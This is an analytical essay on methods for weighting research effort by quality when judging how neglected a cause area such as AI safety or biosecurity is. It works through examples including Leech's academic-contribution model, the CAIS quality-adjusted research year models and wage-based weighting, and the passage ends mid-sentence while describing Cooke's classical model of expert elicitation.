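# Methods for assigning quality weights to research effort in a cause area

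## What a quality weight is and what it changes

Donors, foundations and people planning a career often have to compare very different problems to decide where one more researcher or dollar would help most. A cause area is a problem that people and funders choose to work on, such as pandemic prevention or AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm). The comparison depends partly on how much effort each area already receives. The usual measure is nominal effort, a count of people, hours or dollars that treats every unit as equal, so a researcher who has spent ten years on the central question counts the same as one whose work touches it occasionally.

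A quality weight is a number that expresses the worth of a unit of research effort relative to a reference unit, such as a year's work by a typical specialist. An analyst multiplies each unit of nominal effort by its weight and adds up the results to get the area's effective effort.

### Why existing effort enters the comparison

Existing effort matters because of a framework that compares cause areas by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) created it, and a careers-advice organisation later made it quantitative. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one extra unit of resources does is the product of three ratios:

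$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

From left to right, these are scale (importance), solvability (tractability) and neglectedness. The unit can be a dollar or, as *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out, a researcher-hour. Neglectedness is the reciprocal of the effort already there, so one more person is a 1% increase where 100 people work and a 0.1% increase where 1,000 do. The 80,000 Hours scoring table spans six orders of magnitude for neglectedness, compared with four for solvability.

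The count matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a newcomer to a crowded area is left with worse ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective but already pursued hard by governments and large foundations. A low count is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people who would benefit.

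Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes the number of people or dollars on a problem from what a donor wants to know, which is whether more resources would lead to more promising work. The number is easier to measure, but it matters only as a proxy for the opportunities that remain. He argues that it is difficult to infer those opportunities from the number because returns can diminish on different scales and along curves of different shapes. A headcount adds another difficulty, because it tracks the opportunities already taken only if each person takes about as many as the next.

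### Effective effort

Two things make heads unequal. Relevance is how much a line of work helps with the problem in question, compared with a reference line of work. Skill is how much a worker achieves per hour, compared with a reference worker on the same line. For groups of workers *i*, with *n* people in each, effective effort is

$$E = \sum_i n_i \, r_i \, s_i$$

where *r* is relevance, *s* is skill and their product is the quality weight. A weight of 0.2 can mean average workers on a line of work one-fifth as useful as the reference, or it can mean half the relevance and two-fifths of the skill. Cost-effectiveness models built for the Center for AI Safety use a weighted unit of this sort, the quality-adjusted research year or QARY.

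The choice of reference worker needs care because skill is probably very uneven. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. If 90 of 100 specialists match the median and the other ten achieve ten times as much, the group is equivalent to 190 median specialists, and a newcomer who expects to perform at the median increases the total by 1/190. Adding up weights also assumes that workers can substitute for one another. Five researchers at weight 0.2 count as one specialist, even on a task that no number of partly relevant researchers could do.

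Suppose 100 specialists work on a problem, each with weight 1, and 1,000 researchers in adjacent fields do work that is partly relevant to it. If the adjacent researchers also get weight 1, *E* is 1,100. If they get weight 0.2, an 80% discount like those analysts have applied to academic work on AI safety, *E* is 300. If they get weight 0.02, *E* is 120.

How much this matters to a donor depends on how fast returns diminish. The common assumption is that they are logarithmic, and Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the argument for it at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He considers a field with many separate problems, some needing a week of work and some a century, spread evenly across the orders of magnitude in between, where hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. About as many problems then take 10 to 20 years as take 20 to 40. Solving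 the harder batch takes twice as much work and brings the same benefit. Each doubling of total effort *E* therefore brings roughly the same gain, so the total value is *c* ln *E* for some constant *c*, and the estimated value of one more specialist is *c*/*E*.

| Weight of each adjacent researcher | Effective effort *E* | Value of one more specialist, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1.0 |
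| 0.2 | 300 | 3.7 |
| 0.02 | 120 | 9.2 |

If one analyst gives the adjacent researchers a weight of 0.2 and another gives them 0.02, a tenfold difference, their estimates of the specialist's value differ by a factor of only 2.5. The sum always includes the 100 specialists, so even a weight of zero would raise that value to only 11 times its level in the top row. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, where two points represent a factor of ten, the table spans 1.9 points. 80,000 Hours regards a difference of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call. Weights can therefore change a ranking, but in a case like this they would seldom overturn a clear lead by themselves.

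The same weight applies to anyone who joins from the adjacent group. At weight 0.2, one more adjacent researcher is worth 0.2/300, or 1/1,500 of *c*. At weight 0.02, one more is worth 0.02/120, or 1/6,000 of *c*. A lower weight makes joining the field look more attractive for specialists and less attractive for adjacent researchers.

Marginal value falls in inverse proportion to total effort only if returns are logarithmic. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the product of the three ratios equals marginal impact for any returns curve, but the curve is logarithmic only if importance and tractability stay constant as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail near the beginning or end of a field, and where one discovery is far more valuable than all the others. He also modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the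 last, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. Doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspected that this departure from logarithmic returns came more from the model than from real research.

A more general curve makes marginal value proportional to *E* raised to the power −η, and the logarithm is the case η = 1. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy tended to think of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of the charity evaluator GiveWell with η = 0.375. With that exponent, the 9.2 in the table falls to 2.3, and the disputed choice between 0.2 and 0.02 changes the answer by a factor of 1.4.

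### Direct effort or a weighted total

Much of the work that helps with a problem is aimed at something else. For example, few institutions try to prevent the causes of ageing, but much biomedical research helps indirectly. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from this indirect work. However, 80,000 Hours finds indirect effort "hard to measure, and even harder to adjust for how useful" it is, so it usually counts only direct effort, which is the work of groups that consciously target the problem.

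Counting only direct effort towards neglectedness leaves out other effective work, but the solvability score adjusts for this. 80,000 Hours defines solvability by what doubling direct effort would achieve. If most of the effective work happens elsewhere, doubling the small direct part achieves less, so the solvability score is lower. An analyst may equally well use a weighted total, as long as they use the same total for both neglectedness and solvability.

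The invented field shows why the proviso is needed. Suppose the weight is 0.2, so that *E* is 300, and a 1% rise in effective effort solves 0.15% of the problem. On the weighted basis, 1% is three specialists, who each solve 0.05%. On the direct basis, 1% of the 100 specialists is one person, who raises *E* by a third of a percent and so also solves 0.05%. Mixing the two bases would give the wrong figure for each specialist.

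| Effort used for neglectedness | What a 1% rise solves | Share of the problem solved by one more specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 100 | 0.05% (direct basis) | 0.05% |
| Weighted, 300 | 0.15% (weighted basis) | 0.05% |
| Weighted, 300 | 0.05% (direct basis) | 0.017% |
| Direct, 100 | 0.15% (weighted basis) | 0.15% |

In the third row, the analyst penalizes the problem twice for the same adjacent work, by lowering its solvability and by raising the count, so the specialist looks only a third as useful as she really is. In the bottom row, the analyst leaves out the adjacent work entirely, which makes the specialist look three times as useful as she really is.

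The quality discount itself can be counted twice, with the opposite effect. Suppose an analyst scores solvability against the raw headcount of 1,100 and assumes that a 1% increase consists entirely of specialists. Those 11 people would add 3.7% to *E* and solve 0.55% of the problem, a high score that already reflects how little the adjacent researchers contribute. If the analyst then divides by the discounted total of 300, one specialist appears to solve 0.18% of the problem, almost four times the correct figure of 0.05%.

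Even a consistent analyst gets only approximately the same result per added specialist from doubling direct effort as from doubling the weighted total. In the same field, doubling direct effort would add 100 specialists and solve 4.3% of the problem, or 0.043% per specialist. Doubling the weighted total would add 300 and solve 10.4%, or 0.035% per specialist. The second figure is lower because returns diminish as more specialists are added.

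### This year's effort and the accumulated stock

A count of 300 can mean 300 people working this year or 300 researcher-years since the field began. In another essay on setting priorities among research problems, Cotton-Barratt says that a funder who is alone in a field, and expects to stay alone, should base neglectedness on cumulative investment, using 1/*z*, where *z* is everything invested so far. When others also fund the work and their spending grows exponentially, the simplest estimate uses current annual spending, *R*(0), and takes neglectedness as 1/*R*(0). According to a clarification under *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates*, *R*(0) is annual spending, and the model relates it to past spending by assuming exponential growth.

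If effort grows at a rate *f* per year, the stock is *R*(0)(1 + *f*)/*f*, which is close to *R*(0)/*f* when growth is slow. A field with 300 effective researchers today therefore has a stock of 3,300 researcher-years if it grew at 10% a year, but only 900 if it grew at 50%. These figures assume that the weights have stayed constant. If an adjacent discipline became relevant only recently, its earlier years should get a lower weight, and applying today's weight to the whole history will overstate the stock.

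The effort term needs this much attention because errors in it carry through to the result in full. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the expected benefit per unit of effort is *pB*/(*R*(0) ln(*y*/*z*)), where *R*(0) is current yearly effort, *z* is total effort to date, *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution and *p* is the chance of having one by the time total effort reaches *y*. The estimate of *y* is the least certain input, but it appears only inside a logarithm, and he found it hard for that term to change the result by more than about a factor of ten. For nuclear fusion, he assumed $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by 100 times the effort to date, which gave $22 of benefit per dollar. If he had judged only a fifth of past and present spending relevant, the same calculation would have given about $109.

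### Reliability, validity and manipulability

A weight can come from an analyst's hunch, a panel, a citation count or a language model. Every method can fail in several ways.

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. For human raters, *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* distinguishes agreement between reviewers of the same application from the consistency of one reviewer over time. Validity is how closely a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is how much the work helps solve the problem. Validity requires reliability, since scores that are mostly chance cannot track anything. Manipulability is how far someone with a stake in the result can move a weight without changing the value of the work. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by drawing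 its boundaries differently. An advocate could use weights to make a field look neglected by arguing that the work of researchers in neighboring fields is irrelevant.

Single raters tend to be unreliable. Reliability is usually measured on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. For grant applications, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports single-rater reliabilities of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 in the sciences and about 0.23 in medical research, but it also notes studies that found much closer agreement.

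Averaging helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the amount. Let ρ be the reliability of one rater, so that a share ρ of the variance is signal and 1 − ρ is private error. The average of *k* independent raters keeps the signal and divides the error variance by *k*. Its reliability is therefore

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.2, five raters give a reliability of 1/1.8, or 0.56. Twelve raters give 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected single-rater reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 from earlier studies and calculated that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

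Averaging does not reduce an error that all the raters share. Suppose that of the 0.2 on which raters agree, half reflects the real worth of the work and half reflects a common prejudice, such as a liking for the methods they all learned as students. The average of five raters' scores still has a reliability of 0.56. With a thousand raters the reliability approaches 1, but the correlation between the average score and real worth can never exceed 0.71, because half of the variation that remains after averaging comes from the prejudice. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement may mean the reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

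These indices are usually high when raters put things in the same order or at the same relative distances, but computing effective effort, *E*, requires the actual ratios. A panel could agree perfectly that specialists rank above adjacent researchers and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how far above.

### Small fields with deep disagreements

Most of these assumptions hold less well in AI safety. One reason is that independent raters are scarce. The Kavli Trust, one of the four funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, had 12 reviewers for its 297 applications, and a single application would need all 12 at ρ = 0.2. If only twenty people understand a research agenda well, a panel of twelve will almost certainly include the authors' collaborators, former students and rivals. These ties give raters a motive to bias their scores. They also spread the same opinions through the group,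 so five raters may provide little more information than two.

The weights also cannot be checked against a final outcome. A malaria programme can count deaths, but AI safety research aims for advanced AI that does not cause a catastrophe. Whether it has succeeded may become clear only once and late, and even then we would still not know whose work had helped. Validity studies therefore have to use proxies such as citations, later grants or peer opinion, each of which can favour work that does nothing for the problem.

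Researchers also disagree about what progress would look like, and this disagreement is harder to treat as noise. Suppose half the raters in the invented field think the adjacent work is nearly useless and give it a weight of 0.02, while the other half give it 0.2. The mean weight is 0.11, which none of them believes, and it gives an *E* of 210. If the analyst instead calculates the value of one more specialist under each view and averages the two values, the result is more than a fifth higher, equivalent to an *E* of 171. More raters from the same two camps would make both the mean weight and the average value more precise, but wouldn't help the analyst choose which to use.

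## Weights set by an analyst's own judgement

A single author sets most published quality weights by judgement, usually in a spreadsheet or a few lines of code. These weights take almost no effort to produce, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it.

### Academics working next to AI safety

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech, a PhD student, thought such counts missed a lot of useful work by academics who would never call it AI safety. His 2020 model, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates the share of their work, *SR*, that bears on safety:

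$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

*C* is the share of academic AI work on capabilities (making systems more powerful), and *S* is the share on short-term safety (making existing systems dependable). *CS* is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling extremely advanced AI.

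Leech said that none of these values was obvious and invited readers to put in their own. If *C* is 80%, *S* is 5%, *CS* is 10% and *SL* is 20%, then *SR* is 0.2 × (0.08 + 0.05), or 2.6%, and a field of 90,000 academics contains the equivalent of 2,340 people doing relevant work. Because *SL* multiplies both terms, an error in it changes the result proportionally, so an *SL* of 2% would reduce the estimate to 234. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the relevance of academic work would be near zero.

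He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that a unit of adjacent academic work achieves 80% less than a unit of work aimed directly at the long-term problem. This gives a weight of 0.2 and reduces the 2,340 people to the equivalent of 468 specialists. The 0.2 applies only to work that has already passed the relevance filter. The average weight across all 90,000 academics is about 0.005, so applying 0.2 to the whole discipline would credit it with the work of 18,000 specialists.

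The 80% combines relevance and skill. Academics are mostly not trying to solve the long-term problem, and they also lose time to paperwork and pressure to publish quickly. Leech wanted a lower bound, so he left out industry and ignored the advantages he saw in academia, such as its many senior researchers and access to government funding. Even so, he concluded that academics could be contributing about as much as the specialists, and that AI safety was less neglected than the usual figures implied. He was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but not in any particular estimate of its size. He thought the field should keep its priority because it was still tiny compared with investment in capabilities.

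### Working back from shares of output

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that he gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought the discount was probably larger, because the core problems need focused attention and people trying to do something else will rarely help with them. He also proposed deriving the weight by judging each group's total contribution and working backwards. He guessed that specialists did about 70% of the value-weighted work, which he took to imply a discount much bigger than 80%.

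The inference takes one line of algebra. If *N* specialists have weight 1 and *A* adjacent researchers have weight *w*, the specialists' share of the work is σ = *N*/(*N* + *wA*), so

$$w = \frac{N}{A} \times \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

With σ = 0.7, the last factor is 0.43. The table applies this to an invented field with 100 specialists.

| Adjacent researchers | Specialists' share if *w* is 0.2 | *w* implied by a 70% share | Implied discount |
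|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71% | 0.21 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.043 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.0043 | 99.6% |

Shlegeris's conclusion follows if adjacent researchers outnumber specialists by more than about 2.1 to one, which seems likely because the adjacent researchers can come from a discipline of 90,000 people.

His approach has the advantage, which he did not mention, that the analyst does not need to know how many adjacent researchers there are or where their field ends, because effective effort is *N*/σ, which is 143 in every row. A bad guess of the specialists' share also changes effective effort less than it changes *w*. With 1,000 adjacent researchers, raising the share from 50% to 90% reduces *w* ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.011, but reduces effective effort only from 200 to 111.

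The share is still a guess, and a careful one would require listing both groups' contributions and valuing each. Leech agreed that value weights were "clearly better" than headcounts, and asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to the field. As a small check, he had listed nine useful ideas from about two decades of academic work, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. He had also written that two pieces of specialist work from 2019 alone seemed more significant than these. Shlegeris thought this fitted badly with Leech's claim about relative productivity. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he had come across.

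Other readers' weights differed widely. One reader, Vojta, considered only how much usefulness is lost when a researcher works on a relevant topic without knowing about the long-term risk. He thought the loss might be 10%, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. In a field with 100 specialists and 1,000 adjacent researchers, effective effort would be 1,000 with a 10% loss and 120 with a 98% loss. Another reader, who helped hospitals adopt AI models, believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI systems' outputs had no relevance to existential safety. Leech had named this subfield, transparency, as the most obvious case of overlap. If that reader is right, an average weight for the subfield would be much too high for most of its papers and much too low for the rest.

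Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out that most problems benefit from work aimed at something else, so counting this spillover should lower AI safety's ranking only if AI safety gets more of it than other problems do. He thought this was likely in comparison with climate change, but perhaps not with other very small fields. Leech replied that the absolute level still matters to people planning their work, who need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them. He later said of the whole exercise that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and added that the model could be extremely useful if someone replaced the headcount with any proxy for productivity on the real problem.

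### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building non-profit, published a much more detailed set of weights. It had commissioned cost-effectiveness models to compare ways of drawing people into AI safety research, which measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant as adversarial robustness, which is the study of making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

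Each weight is an exchange rate. If a researcher has an ability of 10, the modellers would swap an hour of that person's work for ten hours from an average researcher. The QARYs that one person produces over a career are

$$k\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,q(t)\;dt$$

where *k* is the weight for the type of job, *a* is ability, *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research and *r* is the relevance of the topic. The other three terms are productivity compared with the person's peak (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance that the person is still in AI (*q*). The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it. In the modellers' simplest example, a $100,000 programme raises the relevance of 100 researchers' work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. Each of them produces 0.6 QARYs that they would not have produced otherwise, so the programme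 yields 60, or 600 per million dollars.

The modellers gave a research scientist a job weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. These weights strongly affect any count that uses them. In an invented group of 10 professors, 30 scientists, 60 engineers and 100 PhD students, the effective total is 146, and the professors account for 100 of that despite being only 5% of the people. The job weights also changed the comparison between a social event and a prize competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Applying them raised the social's value from 180 to 400 QARYs and lowered the prize's from 120 to 45, because many of the people competing for the prize were engineers.

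Adversarial robustness has a relevance weight of 1 by definition. The modellers gave a weight of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and later activated by a trigger. They gave 100 to research on power aversion, which aims to keep AI systems from seeking power.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
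| One PhD student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Hypothetical power aversion prize | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The top two rows are baselines for judging the others. In the first, one year of a scientist's work is worth 84 QARYs. The modellers assumed an ability of 10 and a relevance of 10, which multiply to 100. They also assumed that without the grant the scientist would have worked on something of zero relevance, so there is nothing to subtract. In the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, which multiplies the total by a little under 0.9 on average over the first year. Productivity slightly below its peak reduces the total further, to 84.

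The two prizes show how much the choice of topic matters. The modellers thought that before the trojan prize, half of the contestants' research was on trojans, at relevance 10, and half was on topics of relevance 0.1, for an average of 5.05. (This excludes the engineers, whose later research they did not expect to change.) They thought that entering the contest briefly raised the average to 10, and that 2% of the contestants' research then moved permanently to trojans, which raised the long-term average to 5.15.

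The hypothetical prize moves the same 2% to a topic of relevance 100. If its contestants also start from 5.05, the gain is about 95 instead of 5 during the contest, and 1.9 instead of 0.1 afterwards. Both gains are about 19 times as large, which matches the ratio of 490 to 26 QARYs. A tenfold difference in the weight becomes a nineteenfold difference in the result because many contestants were already working on trojans, so the trojan prize changed less of their work.

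The modellers got their numbers from people who ran such programmes and relied on CAIS staff for the rest. They adjusted the assumptions to make them consistent with one another, and described most of them as second-hand and made after "a short moment of thought". They said their method for estimating relevance was not robust, and recommended that future studies compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. They estimated that two plausible views about relevance could lead to results more than a thousandfold apart. When they varied less contentious inputs, such as labour costs, the results for most programmes changed by less than about a factor of three.

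Several readers questioned the baselines. One could not see how funding one scientist could be worth 84 years of research, or one PhD student 8.7, and expected much less. A modeller confirmed that the scientist's figure came from multiplying ten by ten. For the student, he multiplied the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for the job weight, 5 for the years of funding and about 0.5 for delay, which gives 12.5. He said that correcting the errors in these rough numbers lowers the result to 8.4. He defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students as broadly in line with how hard it is to become a scientist, and said the gap in citations is probably larger.

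This answer explains the arithmetic, but the two tens are still assumptions. Outside readers could check the figures only because the code was published. One reader searched it for the ability of 10, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the figure came from. Another was surprised that one social could be worth about half a QARY per attendee, and noticed that the code divided a total by 400 attendees when its own assumptions implied about 312.

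Openness does not remove the author's preferences. The relevance weights record what CAIS thought of each topic, and several of the programmes were its own. The results do not look like simple self-promotion, since the models put CAIS's summer course for undergraduates at 19 QARYs per million dollars, which is less cost-effective than funding a PhD student. But an organisation that regarded power aversion as a dead end could use the same code, give the topic a weight of 0.1 and find the power aversion prize worse than useless. The choice of unit also matters, because QARYs count only research and so implicitly give lobbyists and politicians who work on AI safety a weight of zero.

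### Weights by years of experience

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania posted a calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum to estimate the value of a career in AI safety. It multiplies each working year by a weight for experience: 0.30 in the first two years, 0.70 in the third and fourth, and 0.80 after that. In the default case, the student would have 3.6 years to work before AI can replace human researchers. These years count as 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years.

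The student described the weights as derived from data and cited a study of researchers at Norwegian universities. *Productivity differences fields of learning, and Lotka's Law* (Kyvik, 1989) reports that the more productive half of tenured staff accounted for almost 85% of the output. That leaves about 15% for the other half, whose average output is about 0.15/0.50, or 0.30, of the mean. The student assumed that beginners resemble this less productive half. The 0.70 is a rough estimate of the output of someone on the boundary between the halves, and the post gives no derivation for the 0.80.

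The evidence is far from enough to justify the calculator's weights. Kyvik's figures describe differences among people who already had tenure, so they cannot show how output grows from the first year of a career to the fifth. They also measure how much people produced, not whether it helped solve any particular problem. The three weights can serve as a cautious guess about one newcomer, but they cannot describe the whole field, because all three are below 1, which is supposed to be the field's average.

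Both the student and Leech wanted to show that something was at least a certain size, so they chose cautious values that worked against their own conclusions. This is a reasonable way to argue for a lower bound, but the weights are poor best estimates for anyone who reuses them. Shlegeris's reply also shows that a value one analyst considers very cautious can look generous to another.

The experience weights matter little in this case, since removing them would only double the result. The student made a larger error by crediting a forecasting group, Samotsvety, with a 0.75% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, 33 times as high. The student had used a language model to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% came from. Because the post listed a source for most inputs, someone who knew the right figure could spot the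 mistake.

One reader thought the biggest omission was the chance that safety research does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. A reader of Leech's model had raised a similar worry about mainstream academic work, most of which seemed to him either neutral or more helpful to capabilities than to safety. A quality weight can therefore be negative. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth, from 10% to 8%, but it assumes the whole field is either helpful or harmful. If some lines of work help while others do harm, each needs its own sign, and people who disagree about the sign will disagree about whether a researcher adds to effective effort or subtracts from it.

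### Billions of dollars adjusted to one

Analysts also use their own judgement to adjust spending figures for quality. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, an 80,000 Hours report on biological disasters severe enough to threaten civilisation. Its summary puts annual spending in the billions and adds, "Our guesstimated quality adjustment yields ~ $1 billion per year."

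Lewis reached the nominal figure, about $3 billion in planned US government spending on biosecurity in 2019, by adding budget lines of $1.6 billion for biosecurity and $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness. He did not publish how he got from $3 billion to $1 billion. He described existing efforts as arrows of different lengths, pointing more or less in the direction of preventing the worst disasters. An analyst could turn this into a calculation by giving each programme an amount and a degree of alignment and adding up the results, but the report does not do this.

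80,000 Hours' current introduction to the subject, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, has moved the $1 billion figure to a note. According to the note, most of that sum comes from work that does not explicitly target catastrophic risks but is still disproportionately useful for reducing them. The main text uses nominal figures, and the implied weight depends heavily on which one an analyst picks.

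| Nominal spending | Amount | Average weight implied by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, 2019 (Lewis) | $3.2 billion | 0.31 |
| US biodefence, 2019 (current profile) | $17 billion | 0.06 |
| World spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks (2024 estimate) | $130 billion | 0.008 |

The top two rows cover the same country and year but differ fivefold because they include different things. Without the steps, readers can't tell which total Lewis discounted or update the $1 billion when budgets change. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, replacing $1 billion with $17 billion lowers the neglectedness score by 2.5 points, and replacing it with $130 billion lowers the score by 4.2. An analyst who makes the switch has to re-estimate solvability on the same basis, which is also hard when the basis is unknown.

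Readers used the figure anyway. In a forum discussion about when AI safety would stop being neglected, one commenter compared the $1 billion for biological risks with spending on AI safety. He reasoned that if AI safety is ten times as important and tractable, the two problems are equally neglected for their importance once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. Someone replied that they were not sure what "quality-adjusted" dollars meant, and added up AI safety grants and laboratory budgets at face value to get about $200 million. Comparing that total with the $1 billion would mean comparing undiscounted dollars with discounted ones. If the first commenter had used the nominal $17 billion for biodefence, his threshold for AI safety would have been $170 billion a year.

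### Pay as a weight for skill

Economists who study innovation can weight researchers by pay instead of judging them one by one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a given amount of research produces less progress than it used to. It divides spending on research and development by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, and calls the result the "effective" number of researchers. If that average is $100,000, a researcher who earns $200,000 counts as two and one who earns $50,000 counts as half. When firms hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits get a lower weight. The method also converts spending on equipment and materials into researchers at the same rate.

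As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less talented, so the graduate pay series may understate how much pay has risen for a graduate of constant ability. Dividing by it would then overstate the number of effective researchers in recent years. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by national income per person instead.

As a measure of skill, pay has a clear advantage over an analyst's hunch. It reflects the judgement of many employers spending their own money, and an analyst who wants a particular answer cannot easily change it. Because pay already reflects skill, counting dollars instead of people weights for skill, at least roughly. Applying a skill discount to salary spending would penalise junior researchers twice, so an adjustment like Lewis's should cover only relevance and any gap between what people earn and what they achieve. The QARY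 baselines happen to be consistent with this. They put the cost of a scientist at $500,000 a year and a PhD student at $50,000, the same ten-to-one ratio as the job weights. They give no cost for a professor, whose weight is 10.

Salary is a worse guide to skill when researchers work for different employers. If a researcher takes a lower salary at a charity because she believes in its work, her salary-based weight falls even though her ability has not changed. Differences in ability may also be larger than differences in salary. Employers' statements about how much they would pay to keep a good hire are a separate kind of evidence, which belongs with funders' own evaluations.

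Pay may not indicate relevance at all. A company pays for work that raises its own profits, while most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who are not its customers. If a safety researcher moves to a team that makes AI systems more powerful and her salary triples, her wage weight also triples, even if she no longer contributes anything to safety.

Bloom and colleagues faced this problem even with a goal as well defined as Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They had to decide how much of each company's research served that goal. One of their measures weights a company's research spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, which for Intel fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Between 1971 and 2014, effective research on Moore's Law rose 8-fold on their narrowest measure, 18-fold on their preferred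 measure and 26-fold on another. All three figures use the same wage series, so the differences come from how they judged relevance. For the 26-fold figure, they also applied a factor of one half, chosen by their own judgement, to the research spending of conglomerates and some newer chip firms, in case even those firms' semiconductor patents covered more than Moore's Law.

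## Structured elicitation of expert judgement

In the study of Moore's Law, effective research grew 8-fold or 26-fold depending on what a few economists judged relevant. One remedy is to ask several people who know the field. In an informal poll, however, people may understand the question differently, the first or most senior speaker may sway the others, and the organiser can decide how to combine the answers after seeing them.

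Elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements from people. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), an article on good practice, describes the result as a probability distribution that expresses what an expert knows about an uncertain quantity. The article says that these judgements are subjective but that experts should still make them as scientifically as possible.

### What structure adds

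Each step of a structured procedure addresses a fault of a poll. The organiser first defines the quantity, so that everyone estimates the same thing. For example, the organiser might ask "How many hours of this research would you exchange for one hour on the reference topic?" rather than "How useful is this line of research?", which has no numerical answer. Each expert then answers alone, which preserves whatever she knows that the others don't. The experts next discuss their facts and reasons, then revise their answers in private so that nobody has to back down in public. Finally, the organiser combines the answers by a rule fixed in advance.

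In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and without talking to each other. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, usually for two or more rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first researches the question and answers privately. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses the differences, and each expert makes a second private estimate. The facilitator usually takes a simple average of the second estimates.

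### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed what he named the classical model, which gives more weight to the opinions of experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. These expert weights are different from quality weights, which would be what the experts are trying to estimate.

For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Some of the questions are target questions, which the analyst wants answered. The others, often about ten, are calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not.

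The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert judges her uncertainty well, true values fall into these intervals with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s* be the shares that actually fell into each interval over *N* calibration questions. As Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains, the analyst measures the mismatch by

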